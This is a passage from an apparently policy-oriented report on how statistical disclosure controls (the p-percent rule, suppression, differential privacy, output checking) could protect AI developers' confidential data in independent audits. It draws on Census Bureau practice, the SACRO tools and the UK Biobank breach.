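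The 90.9 in the table is the k that corresponds to p = 10 in the formula k = 100 × 100/(100 + p). The two concentration rules usually agree, but this dominance rule is slightly stricter. *Magnitude tabular data* recommends the p-percent rule because it compares the error with the exposed firm's own figure, whereas the dominance rule compares it with the total.

Both rules assume that nobody knows more than one contribution, which is doubtful for AI developers. A cloud company might rent processors to several of them. Even though the first group's total passed the test, a company that knew the figures of 30, 10 and 6 could work out that the leader's figure was at most 54, only 8% above the true value. A stricter version of the rule covers such coalitions, but a custodian seldom knows who has pooled which figures. The custodian should at least combine the figures of subsidiaries under the same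 owner before counting contributors, because three contributors with one owner are effectively one.

The rule also works only if p stays secret. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Disclosure Avoidance Methods* (2021) says that the Bureau uses the p-percent rule for data from 1992 onwards and keeps the value of p confidential. Suppose p is 10 and four developers contribute 60, 34, 4 and 2, so the two smallest contribute 6 together, exactly the minimum the rule requires. From the published total of 100, the developer with 34 can work out that the leader contributed at most 66. If it also knows p, it knows that the two smallest firms contributed at least a tenth of the leader's figure, so it can divide 66 by 1.1 and lower the upper limit to 60, which is the leader's actual figure.

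This kind of secrecy is awkward in an audit because the public can't check whether a total was withheld because it broke the rule or because it would have embarrassed someone. A custodian for AI data could let an independent statistician confirm that each refusal followed the rule.

### Withholding the figures next to it

Withholding one number is often not enough. Suppose the four developers in the second group also use 300,000 processors for training, and the custodian publishes that figure along with a combined total of 400,000. Any reader can subtract to recover the withheld 100,000. The custodian therefore has to withhold a second figure, even though it was safe by itself. Statisticians call this complementary suppression. In a large table, software looks for the pattern of gaps that loses the least information, but with only three numbers, the custodian has to give up either the training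 figure or the combined total.

Readers can also use the sums of hidden cells to narrow down their values. *Magnitude tabular data* gives an example with four hidden cells in two rows and two columns. The hidden cells add up to 7 and 3 along the rows and to 6 and 4 down the columns, and none can be negative. The top-left cell can't exceed 6, the sum of its column. The cell below it can't exceed 3, the sum of its row. Since these two cells add up to 6, the top-left cell must be between 3 and 6.

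The custodian has to check that such a range is wide enough. In the second group of developers, readers must not be able to show that the withheld total is below 101, because the developer with 35 could subtract its own figure from 101 and estimate the leader at 66, which is 10% too high.

Firms can also consent to publication, which statisticians call a waiver, and with so few firms, one waiver can change the result. If the developer with 60 waives protection, the rule has to protect only the others, the largest of which has 35. The remainder is still 5, but the limit falls to 10% of 35, or 3.5, so the custodian can publish. The largest developer could then estimate the second developer's 35 as 40, which the rule allows because the estimate is off by 14%, more than the 10% required.

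American agencies have differed over waivers. *Current Federal Statistical Agency Practices*, which describes practice in about 2004, reports that the National Agricultural Statistics Service accepted them for its crop and livestock estimates if every party at risk agreed. The parties could revoke their consent and had to renew it every five years. The agency refused waivers for its Census of Agriculture. A right to revoke would be a nuisance in a series about AI research, because a developer could withdraw just when its figures started to look bad.

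In European foreign-trade statistics, agencies protect only the firms that ask for it. According to *Magnitude tabular data*, the ordinary rules, which protect firms automatically, would have blanked out a very large part of the trade tables, and few firms had complained about publication. AI developers would probably all ask for protection, but the rule would still require them to say which figures they wanted to hide, and the custodian could publish the list of requests.

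### What an average gives away

An average reveals as much as a total to a reader who knows how many firms it covers, because the reader can multiply to recover the total. If four developers report speed-ups of 1.2, 1.4, 1.5 and 2.0, and the custodian publishes the average, 1.525, the developer at 2.0 can multiply by four, subtract its own figure and divide the remaining 4.1 by three. It then knows that its rivals average about 1.37 and that it is well ahead of them, which could be commercially valuable information.

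The p-percent rule would allow this average easily. The two slower developers add up to 2.6, while the limit is only 0.2. In fact almost any three developers would pass, because speed-ups are all of a similar size and the rule was made for quantities such as sales, where one firm can be a thousand times larger than another. The rule also assumes that competitors know very little about the smaller contributions. An extended version, called the (p,q) rule, supposes that a competitor can already estimate their sum to within q%. The custodian then withholds a total if

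T − x1 − x2 < (p/q) × x1.

With p = 10, the average fails if q is below about 7.7. In other words, the developer at 1.5 can estimate the leader's speed-up to within 10% if it can guess the sum of the two slower speed-ups to within 0.2. Companies that hire one another's researchers could well manage that.

This is even easier when some developers publish their own speed-ups, which weakens the protection of those that don't. If the developers at 1.2 and 1.4 publish theirs, the developer at 1.5 can subtract those two figures and its own from the total of 6.1 and learn that the fourth developer's speed-up is 2.0.

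The risk of disclosure is greatest when the membership changes. If the developer with a speed-up of 2.0 leaves the scheme and the other three speed-ups don't change, the average falls from 1.525 to 1.37. Anyone can multiply the old average by four and the new one by three, subtract, and recover 2.0 to within a rounding error. The Census Bureau's rule of rounding to four significant digits wouldn't help, because 1.525 has exactly four. Rounding to one decimal place would help considerably, because the published averages would be 1.5 and 1.4, and the departing developer's speed-up could be anything from about 1.45 to 2.15.

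When readers can isolate a group by comparing two published samples, the U.S. Census Bureau calls that group an implicit sample and requires it to pass the same tests as any other sample. Here the implicit sample is a single developer, so the Bureau would block the second average. Blocking it would be correct, but a developer that disliked the series could then interrupt it by leaving.

Replacing a departing developer solves only part of the problem. If a new developer joins at 1.3 as the old one leaves, the average becomes 1.35, and outsiders learn only that the old developer was 0.7 faster than the new one. But the new developer knows its own figure, so it can add 0.7 to get the old developer's figure of 2.0.

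In practice, speed-ups would change between releases, which would make all these calculations less accurate. The custodian could make them harder still by fixing the membership for several years, publishing once a year and rounding heavily, but it couldn't promise complete safety. Ritchie points out that for any table, there is another that would isolate one respondent if it were subtracted from the first. To be sure that no such table will ever be published, the custodian would have to know everything that anyone will ever publish from the data. The Census Bureau can treat many of these combinations as remote possibilities because it has millions of records, but with only four developers, a rival could try them all on paper.

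### Adding noise

Differential privacy avoids the question of who knows what. The custodian adds random noise to a result, enough of it that the published number would look much the same if any one respondent's data were different. Formally, take any two datasets D and D′ that differ only in one respondent's data, and any set S of possible results. A procedure M satisfies differential privacy if

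Pr[M(D) is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) is in S].

The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the guarantee, and smaller values protect more. If ε is 1, no result can be more than about 2.7 times as likely under one dataset as under the other. A rival who thought a developer's speed-up was equally likely to be 1.2 or 2.0 could become at most 73% confident in either value after seeing the result. This holds even if the rival already knows every other developer's figure, so the method is attractive for an industry whose competitors know a lot about each other.

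The guarantee requires far too much noise when there are only four developers. A common method draws the noise from the Laplace distribution, a symmetrical curve with a sharp peak at zero. The distribution's scale is the largest change one respondent could cause in the result, divided by ε. If speed-ups can lie between 1 and 5, one developer can move the average of four by up to (5 − 1)/4 = 1. With ε = 1, the scale is therefore 1 and the standard deviation is √2, or about 1.4.

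The true average in the example was 1.525. With this much noise, the published number would fall below 1 about 30% of the time, suggesting that AI slows research down. Reducing the standard deviation to 0.1 would take 57 developers. With four developers, the custodian could also reach 0.1 by weakening the guarantee, but it would have to raise ε to about 14. A result could then be more than a million times as likely under one dataset as under the other, so the guarantee would give almost no protection.

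Narrower bounds help a little. If the custodian assumed that no speed-up exceeds 2, the standard deviation would drop to about 0.35. But the custodian would then have to record any developer above 2 as exactly 2, which could hide a sudden acceleration that a government would want to know about. Repeated releases also weaken the protection. Four quarterly averages with ε = 1 each have a combined ε of 4, because readers can average out some of the noise.

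*Statistics-Friendly Confidentiality Protection for Establishment Data, with Applications to the QCEW* (2025) proposes a way to adapt the idea to business data, where firms differ enormously in size. Its definition adjusts the protection to a firm's size by comparing firms on a square-root scale. One step on that scale takes a firm with 100 workers to 121, and a firm with 10,000 workers to 10,201. The larger firm can therefore hide a bigger difference in headcount, but a smaller one as a percentage of its workforce.

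The general approach is to hide differences up to a chosen size, and a simplified version for speed-ups shows how much protection that gives up. Suppose the custodian applies ε = 1 only to differences of 0.2. The standard deviation of the noise on the average then falls to about 0.07, which is usable. But 1.2 and 2.0 are four such steps apart, so a result can be up to 55 times as likely for one as for the other. Rivals couldn't tell 1.9 from 2.1, but if they knew the other figures they could often tell a slow developer from a fast one. Some developers might accept this because it protects the exact figure, but not those that want to hide how they compare with rivals.

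### Employees and tasks inside one developer

The prospects are much better when the auditor studies people and tasks within a single company. Suppose 500 researchers at one developer report speed-ups between 1 and 5. With ε = 1, the noise on their average has a standard deviation of about 0.01, so the auditor could protect every researcher and still publish a precise result. She could also use the simpler rules, requiring at least ten researchers behind each figure and applying the p-percent rule to stop a team's total AI spending from revealing what its heaviest user spends.

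Whoever checks a table for disclosure risk has to count the researchers behind each cell, not just the tasks. One researcher may have logged 300 tasks, so a cell with hundreds of tasks can still describe one person. The Census Bureau handles a similar problem by counting firms or people even when the analysis concerns something else.

The auditor also has to consider what managers could learn, because they know who belongs to which team. *Frequency tables*, another chapter of the European handbook, gives the example of a table in which every married person in an area works full time. Anyone with a married neighbour there can learn that the neighbour works full time without finding them in the table. Similarly, if all 12 members of a team say that AI doesn't speed up their work, their manager knows each member's answer. A minimum count of ten wouldn't prevent this, so the auditor should also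 look for cells that contain a whole team.

Categories need to stay the same from table to table. The same chapter shows two tables of hours worked. The lowest band in the first is under 20 hours and contains six men, while the lowest band in the second is under 25 hours and contains seven, so exactly one man works between 20 and 24 hours. An auditor who sorted tasks by length could expose an unusual project in the same way if she changed the bands between reports.

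Pooling employees from several developers may not protect a developer that employs most of the people in the sample. The Census Bureau's handbook gives the example of a sample of 1,000 workers, 950 of whom work for one firm. The other 50 come from 50 firms of about the same size, so the sample would pass a test based on firm size. Yet the results could reveal the whole distribution of earnings at the firm that employs the 950. The Bureau therefore also checks what share of the sampled workers each firm employs.

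An industry-wide survey of AI researchers would often fail that check, since one or two developers could supply most of the answers. The custodian could give every developer equal weight, but it would then publish an average of a few company figures, with all the problems described above. Promising immunity to researchers who answer the survey wouldn't by itself keep their company's results secret.

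### The developer itself

An audit of Anthropic's 26% figure has only one respondent, so every rule above would hide the result. Under the p-percent rule, the remainder is zero, which is less than any percentage of the company's figure. Adding noise would make the figure useless. A share can lie anywhere between 0% and 100%, so with ε = 1 the noise would have a standard deviation of about 141 percentage points.

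Leaving out a company's name offers little protection, as METR's anonymised statements about four companies illustrate. Each company can rule itself out, leaving three candidates, and a public announcement or a change of staff may narrow them down further.

The company's consent at the start avoids the problem, but the terms matter too. Suppose a custodian releases a verdict only if it reveals nothing that the company hasn't already published. The custodian could confirm a published figure of 26%, but couldn't report that the true figure is 11%, because 11% is new and confidential. Readers would soon learn to take silence as a sign that the claim was wrong. A sound rule has to fix the form of the verdict before anyone knows the result. For example, the company could agree that the auditor will say whether the true figure is within five percentage points of the claim and, if it isn't, whether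 it is higher or lower. This would reveal little about the exact number, and the auditor would publish the verdict whether or not the company liked it.

### Research methods

A training method is secret because of what it is, however many people or records are behind it. A table might show, for example, that 4,000 of a developer's tasks concerned a technique that no rival knows it is using. The table would pass any minimum count, no single researcher would dominate it, and noise that changed 4,000 to 3,997 would not hide the technique. A larger count would make the leak worse, because rivals could infer that the developer takes the technique seriously.

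Column headings, task categories and explanations can all reveal a company's research methods. An auditor who writes that AI agents helped most with one kind of experiment tells competitors that the company runs that kind of experiment. She may have to use broader categories, such as "coding" or "data preparation", although these make it harder for readers to judge whether the AI was doing difficult work.

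The Census Bureau comes closest to this problem when researchers ask to take their computer programs out of a data centre. Its staff read the code and the comments, because either may reveal something about the data. Researchers can't take out a program that contains a median income copied from the confidential file, or non-public details of how the Bureau has configured its computers. For files with tax data, the variable names can't be released either, so researchers replace them with invented ones. No threshold or formula could find these things, so the reviewer has to know what is sensitive and recognise it when reading the program.

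Bureau staff can do this because they know the Bureau's files and computers. An outside custodian would have more trouble with an AI developer's notes, since what looks like ordinary jargon may describe a method that took a year to find. The people best able to recognise such a method work for the developer, and they also have the most to gain from deleting an unwelcome finding along with it.

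## How outputs are reviewed and how well the checking works

A researcher must show that a table is safe to release before taking it out of a US research data centre, and Census Bureau staff then check her evidence. The rules are most precise for counts and regressions. Reviewers rely much more on judgement when the output is text, and there is little published evidence on how often they make mistakes.

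### A release request in the United States

Suppose the economist studying robots wants to publish a regression that compares hiring at firms with and without robots. Following FSRDC's *Disclosure Avoidance Review Procedures* (2024), she puts her clearance request on the Bureau's server as two sets of files. One contains only the results she wants to receive. The other contains the memo, sample statistics, all the programs she used, and proof that she has rounded her numbers.

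Her project's lead investigator must approve the request. The data centre's administrator checks it and passes it to a disclosure avoidance officer, who can release the results, ask for changes or refer the request to the Disclosure Review Board. The Board's members know statistics but come from varied backgrounds, so she has to explain any specialised terms and describe how she will use the results. If she edits a file during the review, the Bureau treats it as a new request.

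The 2023 edition of the U.S. Census Bureau's methods handbook contains the rules for reporting numbers. Researchers round counts of firms more heavily than other estimates, so 213 firms become 200, and they report any count below 15 as "fewer than 15". They usually can't report a true median, because it may be one firm's actual figure, so they average at least 11 values from the middle of the distribution. For tax data, the usual minimum of three firms rises to 10 for a single state and 100 for a ZIP code.

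The Bureau wants researchers to publish mainly regressions, and considers coefficients less risky than totals and averages. But a researcher who reports a coefficient for owning robots has to count both the firms with robots and the firms without them, because even a sample of 5,000 firms doesn't protect confidentiality if only two of them have no robots.

The researcher also has to look for implicit samples, which readers can isolate by subtraction. The Bureau gives an example with 100 firms, of which 48 have employees and 30 are large. Readers can't tell from these figures how many large firms have no employees. But if she also publishes results for the 27 large firms with employees, readers can work out that there are three large firms without employees, 21 small firms with them and 49 small firms without. She has to test these groups only if she publishes the same estimates for all the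 samples. She also has to compare her new results with her earlier ones and with anything she knows others have published from the data.

Corrections can create the same problem. If she removes two firms she had misclassified and reruns her regression, readers could learn about those firms by comparing the two versions, so the Bureau may refuse to release the new one. An economist can mostly avoid this by finalizing her sample before she requests a release. In an audit, the same rule could leave the public with a figure that the auditor knows is wrong, so she should at least be free to withdraw it publicly.

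The Bureau also limits how many results she can take out, because someone with enough results from the same records might be able to reconstruct the records. An officer can approve up to 5,000 estimates from a sample, as long as the sample has at least 30 firms or people for each estimate. Requests outside these limits go to the Board. A coefficient and its standard error count as one estimate, a graph with 40 points counts as 40, and a corrected estimate counts again.

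The researcher's wording also matters. The quicker process for signs and significance doesn't cover a statement that an effect is "large" or that two results are "similar". Such statements reveal something about size, so she has to supply the full evidence. Research notes go through the full review even if they contain no numbers, because language is imprecise. In program code, an income cutoff of 100,000 is usually fine but one of 104,326 isn't, because she seems to have chosen it after looking at the data. Two sworn researchers in different data centres can't discuss an unreleased number, even on the centres' own phones. FSRDC suggests that they open the same document and refer to the number by its position, such as column 2, row 5.

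The Bureau doesn't fully control its own rules. According to the Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026), a Department of Commerce order in June 2026 banned the Bureau from adding random noise to its new official statistics. The Bureau now has to publish less detail or, as a last resort, withhold figures. Outside researchers at the data centres can still use other methods if their papers carry the usual disclaimer. Before handing over any data, an AI developer would want to know who could change the rules in this way.

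### Fixed rules and trained judgement

UK practice gives checkers more discretion. Under principles-based review, a trained checker may allow an exception to the usual thresholds. *A Multi-Language Toolkit for the Semi-Automated Checking of Research Outputs* (Preen, Albashir and colleagues, 2022) defends this approach on the grounds that it is extremely difficult to write a rule that is neither too strict nor too loose. Its example is zeros in tables, which a fixed rule would treat alike. A zero may reveal that nobody in a region earns more than a certain amount, which is information about everyone who lives there. But a zero for people who were born without an organ and later got cancer in it reveals nothing.

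A researcher who wants an exception has to show that the output discloses nothing sensitive, that it is important, and that the request is exceptional. The checker then decides. This works only if both understand disclosure risks, so both take training.

The US rules are less rigid than this comparison suggests, because the Board can grant exemptions and officers can overlook harmless references to data in a program. For an audit of an AI developer, fixed rules seem better wherever they fit, because the auditor and the company could predict what would pass and neither would gain much by pressuring the checker. The custodian would still have to rely on judgement for text and research methods, where counting people doesn't help.

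### Software that helps the checkers

Two expert staff typically check each output before release, according to the *SACRO* project page from DARE UK, a UK programme on research with sensitive data. This is expensive and can delay researchers. The SACRO (Semi-Automated Checking of Research Outputs) project produced free tools that do some of the routine checks while the researcher is still working.

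Preen and colleagues built the tools to work with ordinary statistical software. To make a table, a researcher types "acro" before her usual command. The software tests each cell against the facility's thresholds, shows her which cells fail and why, and hides them if she wants. By default, it requires at least ten people in a cell. It also checks that a regression has at least ten more observations than estimated coefficients, because otherwise the equation may nearly reproduce the data. These defaults are public, unlike the Census Bureau's p, and each facility can change them.

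When the researcher has finished, the software saves her results, the test outcomes and any requests for exceptions in files for a human checker. The sample request in Preen and colleagues' demonstration reads "Trust me, I'm a professor!" The software only records such requests, so the checker has to reject any that are unjustified.

A pass from the software means that an output has met some minimum standards, and a person still decides whether to release it. The version that Preen and colleagues describe checks each result as the researcher produces it and doesn't compare tables with each other, so it can't find implicit samples. They explain that checking for these would require the researcher to find all the other relevant results and supply much more information about them. The researcher and the checker therefore still have to do one of the hardest parts of the review by hand.

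### How often checkers miss something

Published measurements of how well these checks work seem to be scarce. FSRDC tells researchers to allow for a wait of six weeks or more, down from at least eight in 2024, but the US disclosure handbooks contain no figures for how long a reviewer spends on a request or what share of risky outputs gets through.

Evidence on the British tools is also thin. Preen and colleagues report that automated tests cover more than 99% of their Python code. Such tests can show that the software runs as intended, but not how many leaks it would catch in real research. DARE UK (2024) claims that the tools let checkers concentrate on difficult outputs and work more consistently, but a project's claims about its own product are weak evidence. Green's *Testing SACRO in the wild* describes trials with real users, some of whom couldn't run the software properly because they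 had older versions of their statistical packages. The software also couldn't interpret a well-established command in the statistics program Stata that creates variables and runs a regression in one step. Green's team was still inviting researchers to complete a survey on waiting times and their experience of output checking.

A custodian could test its reviewers fairly easily by adding outputs that contain planted leaks to their normal work and counting how many leaks they catch. Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues (2026), in *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes*, want similar checks on tests in which someone tries to identify a person in released data, because a failed attempt may mean that the data are safe or that the attempt was too weak. They want researchers to validate such tests on cases where the answer is known, and to state how small a leak each test can detect, how biased it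 is and how uncertain its result is.

Measuring how often reviewers miss leaks would require planting many of them. If a reviewer caught all 20 planted leaks, the true miss rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 1% would require the reviewer to catch about 300 without a miss. The custodian could also plant harmless outputs to see how many the reviewers block. In AI audits, half of these should make the developer look good and half should make it look bad. If the reviewers blocked more of the unflattering ones, they would be protecting the company's reputation as well as its secrets.

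### Confidentiality and unwelcome findings

When the U.S. Census Bureau approves a result, it confirms only that the result meets the disclosure requirements. It doesn't check whether the research meets its quality standards, so FSRDC requires a disclaimer on every paper. The economist could publish a badly designed regression as long as it didn't reveal any firm's confidential information.

Reviewers can refuse results for some reasons other than an actual leak. They can refuse results outside the approved topic. FSRDC also tells researchers that the Bureau wants to avoid even the perception of disclosure, because firms might stop answering surveys if they thought their data were getting out. In principles-based review, the checker has to consider whether a result is important enough to justify an exception, which comes close to judging the finding. None of these grounds lets a reviewer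 block a result because it is unwelcome, but the US disclosure handbooks don't explicitly forbid doing so, and they mention no appeal against the Board's decisions.

Allowing reviewers to withhold results that might create a perception of disclosure probably matters little at the Census Bureau, which has no obvious reason to care whether a study finds that robots increase hiring. It matters much more if the company under audit reviews the output, as OpenAI did when it redacted a report by METR. A company could make this objection to almost any criticism, so an AI audit shouldn't accept it as a reason to withhold results.

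The Social Security Administration, which supplies some of the Bureau's data, has a narrower right that would suit AI developers better. It sees results from certain datasets after the Bureau clears them, and has 24 to 72 hours to object to disclosure. A developer's right to redact confidential details from an outsider's report could have similar limits. The developer would have to name the secret it wanted to protect and meet a deadline, and the custodian would decide whether the objection was valid. A week might be a fairer deadline than three days, since the developer may have to ask several teams whether a passage describes their work.

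The custodian should also prefer rewording to deletion. When a cell fails the Bureau's tests, the Bureau prefers to combine it with other cells. If that isn't possible, the researcher replaces the number with a "D" and notes that she has withheld it for disclosure reasons. She may use an "S" for a number she leaves out by her own criteria. An audit report could use similar marks to show readers whether the developer or the auditor removed something.

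### One table from an imaginary developer

Suppose a developer gives an auditor the logs of 40,000 research tasks by 500 researchers, all of whom used AI at least once. The auditor runs a regression to estimate how completion time changes when researchers use AI, controlling for the difficulty of each task and the computing power it needed. She wants to publish one estimate for the whole company and one for each team.

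| Team | Researchers with AI-assisted tasks | Researchers with unassisted tasks | Change in completion time with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 141 | 61 | −31% |
| Evaluation | 94 | 38 | −24% |
| Infrastructure | 199 | 2 | −52% |
| Sparse Memory | 52 | 19 | −12% |
| Lark | 14 | 14 | +6% |

Under the Bureau's ordinary rules, the whole table fails because every worker in it has the same employer. A similar Bureau rule for one set of university data requires every table to cover at least three universities. If the developer has agreed beforehand to be named, the auditor can apply the rules to researchers instead of firms.

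Four of the five teams meet even a minimum of ten researchers on each side of the comparison. Infrastructure fails because only two of its researchers did any tasks without AI. If the auditor only left out that row, readers could still learn something about Infrastructure by comparing the company-wide estimate with the other four. The auditor could instead merge Infrastructure with Lark. Together they have 16 researchers who did tasks without AI, so the merged row passes.

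The merged estimate could be badly misleading, though. Of the 213 people with AI-assisted tasks, 199 work on infrastructure, while 14 of the 16 with unassisted tasks come from Lark. Unless the auditor adjusts for team, she is largely comparing two kinds of work. A confidentiality reviewer would have no reason to object, so someone else has to check the statistics. This problem will probably get worse as fewer researchers do anything without AI.

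The auditor also has to check that one or two people didn't log most of a team's tasks. She can't publish many estimates, because the 30-to-one rule lets an officer approve only 16 at a developer with 500 researchers. The company-wide estimate and the four remaining team estimates, with a sample size for each of the five, would use ten of those. If she corrected an error and reissued all five estimates for the same samples, she would have one left. At a developer with 100 researchers, an officer could approve only three. The Board could approve more, but an audit with regular updates would constantly need its approval.

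The auditor needs to recode computing power. If she reports that the average task used 1,300 processor-hours, anyone who knows there were 40,000 tasks can calculate that they used 52 million processor-hours in total. She should leave out the average and report how completion time changes when a task's computing power doubles, which doesn't reveal the absolute amount.

Project names need recoding too. A name like "Lark" reveals nothing by itself, but rivals could connect it with any leaked document that mentions the project. "Sparse Memory" is worse because it describes a research method. The auditor could call the group "Team C" instead, much as researchers at the U.S. Census Bureau rename tax variables.

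Recoding can't prevent every disclosure. Suppose the auditor adds a note that AI saves Team C less time because most of its tasks involve retraining a model from scratch. The note contains no numbers or names, so a statistician would probably clear it, but a machine-learning researcher at a rival company might work out what sort of method Team C is testing. The custodian therefore needs a reviewer who knows the field well enough to notice this risk and doesn't work for the developer. People who have recently left AI companies may be the best candidates, but they would need the same restrictions on their next job as the auditor.

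### Text logs and AI agents

Rules for tables don't help much in reviewing the logs themselves. A log of an AI agent's work can run to thousands of words and mix routine error messages with file names, code and remarks about experiments. The Bureau's limits on volume don't help either, because nobody can count the estimates in a paragraph of conversation.

The simplest solution is to keep the logs inside the facility and release only what the auditor has coded from them. For each task, she might record whether a person had to step in and whether the AI's work was usable, then publish the totals. If she needs to quote an example, the custodian can treat it like a research note and review every word. This limits her to short excerpts, because a reviewer reading 250 words a minute would need about 17 hours just to read 50 logs of 5,000 words each.

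Language models may eventually help produce less detailed versions of outputs. *Contextual Candour* (2026) describes a way to train models to match the detail in their answers to what a user is authorised to see. In tests on business and clinical material, models trained this way leaked less than models that relied on prompts or ordinary supervised training. But the researchers used synthetic and adapted data, had other language models judge the answers, and left tests on real organisational data for later. A custodian could use such a model to draft a summary, but a person should still decide whether to release it.

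The auditor may also want AI agents to do some of the analysis, since she can't read all 40,000 logs herself. If an agent runs on another company's servers, every log it processes leaves the facility without review, and that company may be a rival of the developer. The agent would therefore have to run inside the facility, without internet access. The custodian would also have to review anything the agent writes about the logs, because it may repeat confidential details that the auditor doesn't recognise.

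Agents would also make implicit samples harder to track. An agent could try hundreds of slightly different samples in an afternoon, and the auditor might not know which ones produced the results she wants to publish. The facility should record every sample automatically. Tools like SACRO could check each result as the agent produces it, but agents may well write unusual code, and even a familiar Stata command caused trouble in the trials.

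The auditor might train a model to rate how much AI contributed to each task, and want to take it out so that other researchers can test it. The model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, may contain details from individual logs. Brännvall and colleagues explain that a trained model can fall anywhere between a summary of its training data and a copy of it, and that nobody can withdraw the weights once they are shared. Butler-Cole and Davy, in *SACRO*, warn that UK research facilities don't have the resources or skills to assess such risks. Until a custodian can assess them, the model should stay inside the custodian's facility, and researchers who want to check its ratings should run it there.

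## What the operating record shows

Research data centres have worked under rules like these for more than twenty years. Evidence is available on how many people use them, what research they make possible and how long approval takes. A recent data leak from a similar facility is also well documented.

### Scale and cost

The Census Bureau's web page *Federal Statistical Research Data Centers*, revised in February 2026, lists 37 centres in the United States. Outside researchers had completed or were working on more than 600 projects with the Bureau's confidential data, according to a count still on its website in 2025. The research data centre (FDZ) of Germany's Institute for Employment Research counts only the work of each half-year. It had 1,433 users on 663 projects in the second half of 2025, and both numbers have changed little since 2023.

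The universities and other institutions that host the US centres generally pay for the labs, and many charge outside researchers fees. Figures for the total cost are hard to find. Agency staff must review applications, so access also depends on federal budgets.

A custodian for AI developers would handle far fewer projects than the FDZ. Auditing four developers three times a year each would give it 12, compared with the FDZ's 663. It would still need a secure facility and reviewers who understand machine learning, so each audit would probably cost much more than a typical economics project.

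### Research that needed firm-level records

Chad Syverson reports in *What Determines Productivity?* (2011) that in a typical US manufacturing industry, the plant at the 90th percentile of productivity makes almost twice as much as the plant at the 10th percentile from the same measured inputs. Public statistics give only the industry's total output and inputs, so they don't show this difference.

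Lucia Foster, John Haltiwanger and C. J. Krizan (2006) used Census Bureau records to find out why American retail became more productive in the 1990s. Nearly all the growth came from productive new shops replacing much less productive ones that closed, rather than from existing shops improving. The economists had to follow individual shops from year to year to see this.

An AI developer's average speed-up could rise for a similar reason. Suppose AI speeds up one kind of project by a factor of 1.2 and another by 2.0. If researchers divide their projects equally between the two kinds, the average is 1.6. If the second kind later makes up three-quarters of the projects, the average rises to 1.8, though AI hasn't become any more useful on either kind. An auditor with only the two averages might conclude that the AI had improved, but with records of individual projects she could separate a change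 in the mix of projects from an improvement in the AI.

Data centres continue to support this kind of work. The Census Bureau's *New Economic & Social Science Research Published in the CES Working Paper Series* lists 16 papers from the third quarter of 2023, on subjects such as unionisation and workplace closures. But Dinlersoz, Foster and colleagues (2025) write in *Measuring Artificial Intelligence Use by Businesses* that it isn't clear how AI will affect productivity at the businesses that adopt it.

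These studies also rely on the Bureau asking every factory or shop the same questions. AI developers keep logs in their own formats, and what one company records as a single task another may record as ten. Before an auditor could compare developers, someone would have to write common definitions and persuade the companies to use them.

### The UK Biobank breach

In April 2026, sellers on a Chinese shopping site offered health data on 500,000 British volunteers. The data came from UK Biobank, a charity that supplies health data to researchers around the world. UK Biobank holds personal information rather than company secrets, but its access arrangements were similar to those of a remote data centre. UK Biobank's *Oversight Committee Report* (2026) gives a detailed account of what went wrong.

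From 2012, approved researchers could download UK Biobank's data, without names or addresses, to their own computers. They signed a contract that required them to delete the data when their project ended. In mid-2024 UK Biobank began requiring most researchers to work on its cloud platform and restricted downloads of participants' records. Researchers could still download their results, and nobody checked whether those files contained participants' records.

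On 14 April an anonymous researcher e-mailed UK Biobank about one of the listings. Staff then reviewed more than 160 listings on the site. Most offered either help with analysis or summary statistics that anyone could get free, but three seemed to offer records of individual participants. UK Biobank traced those three to approved projects at Chinese hospitals.

In one case, the project's lead investigator said that a postgraduate who wasn't registered on the project had used a colleague's login. In another, a temporary employee got in through a registered researcher's account. UK Biobank believes that the people involved in all three cases modified the records before exporting them, but it hasn't established who was responsible in the third. Its committee warns that it relies heavily on the hospitals' accounts of what happened and has had little opportunity to verify them.

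The first public account was more reassuring about how the data got out. According to the Associated Press' *Health data of 500,000 members of a UK project offered for sale* (2026), the technology minister, Ian Murray, told Parliament that three research institutions had legitimately downloaded the data. He said nobody had bought any, but he couldn't rule out that someone could identify a participant, because the records might include details such as month of birth and lifestyle habits.

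UK Biobank banned the investigators and institutions and shut its platform to every other researcher. It won't reopen the platform until it has an output check, which will probably be manual at first. It had already planned an automated system, which it now expects in early 2027. The committee writes that an incident like this "should no longer be possible" once either check is in place. That seems too confident, because output checkers can miss things.

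An output check also wouldn't have prevented the use of borrowed logins. UK Biobank had approved the registered researchers and bound their institutions by contract, but other people were using the accounts. An administrator in a physical data centre might notice a stranger at a desk. A remote system for AI auditors would need another way to confirm who is at the keyboard, and should probably check repeatedly during a session as well as at login.

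### What a clean record would prove

Figures on how often the Census Bureau has suspended or banned researchers are hard to find. Even if a custodian knew of no breaches, that would be only limited evidence that its system was secure.

Suppose a network has completed 600 projects without a known breach. If it would have detected every breach, it can be 95% confident that the true breach rate is below about 0.5% of projects. If it would have detected only one in ten, the limit rises to about 5%, or 30 of the 600 projects. Most custodians can't tell which assumption is closer to the truth.

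UK Biobank's experience gives some reason to doubt that a custodian would discover a leak. It already employed a company to monitor the internet and the dark web, but it learned of the listings from an anonymous e-mail. It obtained archived activity logs from its platform provider only after the incident, and says they may be incomplete. These sellers also had to advertise to find customers, whereas an AI developer that learned a rival's training method from an auditor would have every reason to keep it secret. A custodian would be even less likely to discover that kind of leak.

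The custodian could at least check its logs routinely for unusual logins and large exports. It could also hire people to try to get data out, and publish how often they succeed. A company deciding whether to hand over its data should give more weight to such tests than to a clean record.

### The dispute over the Five Safes

*Not Fit for Purpose* (2020), by Chris Culnane, Benjamin Rubinstein and David Watts, argues that the Five Safes framework is fundamentally flawed. The paper says the framework uses the language of safety but gives custodians no means of preferring strong technical protection to weak protection. It also objects that the framework treats disclosure risk as fixed, doesn't require anyone to reassess that risk, and is disconnected from existing legal protections.

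UK Biobank shows that an organisation can use the Five Safes to describe its policies while leaving out one of the framework's main protections. Its committee describes the access policies in place since 2012 as aligned with the framework, yet the charity didn't check outputs even after it moved researchers to its platform.

Ritchie and Green can reasonably defend the framework, because they reject the idea that an organisation can be "Five Safes compliant". The framework's own guide, *Using the Five Safes*, lists checks on all outputs among a secure facility's typical controls. By that standard, UK Biobank's platform had an obvious gap, which anyone who seriously asked the framework's fifth question would have found. But much of the criticism still holds, because the framework can help a careful custodian find a weakness but can't make a custodian fix it.

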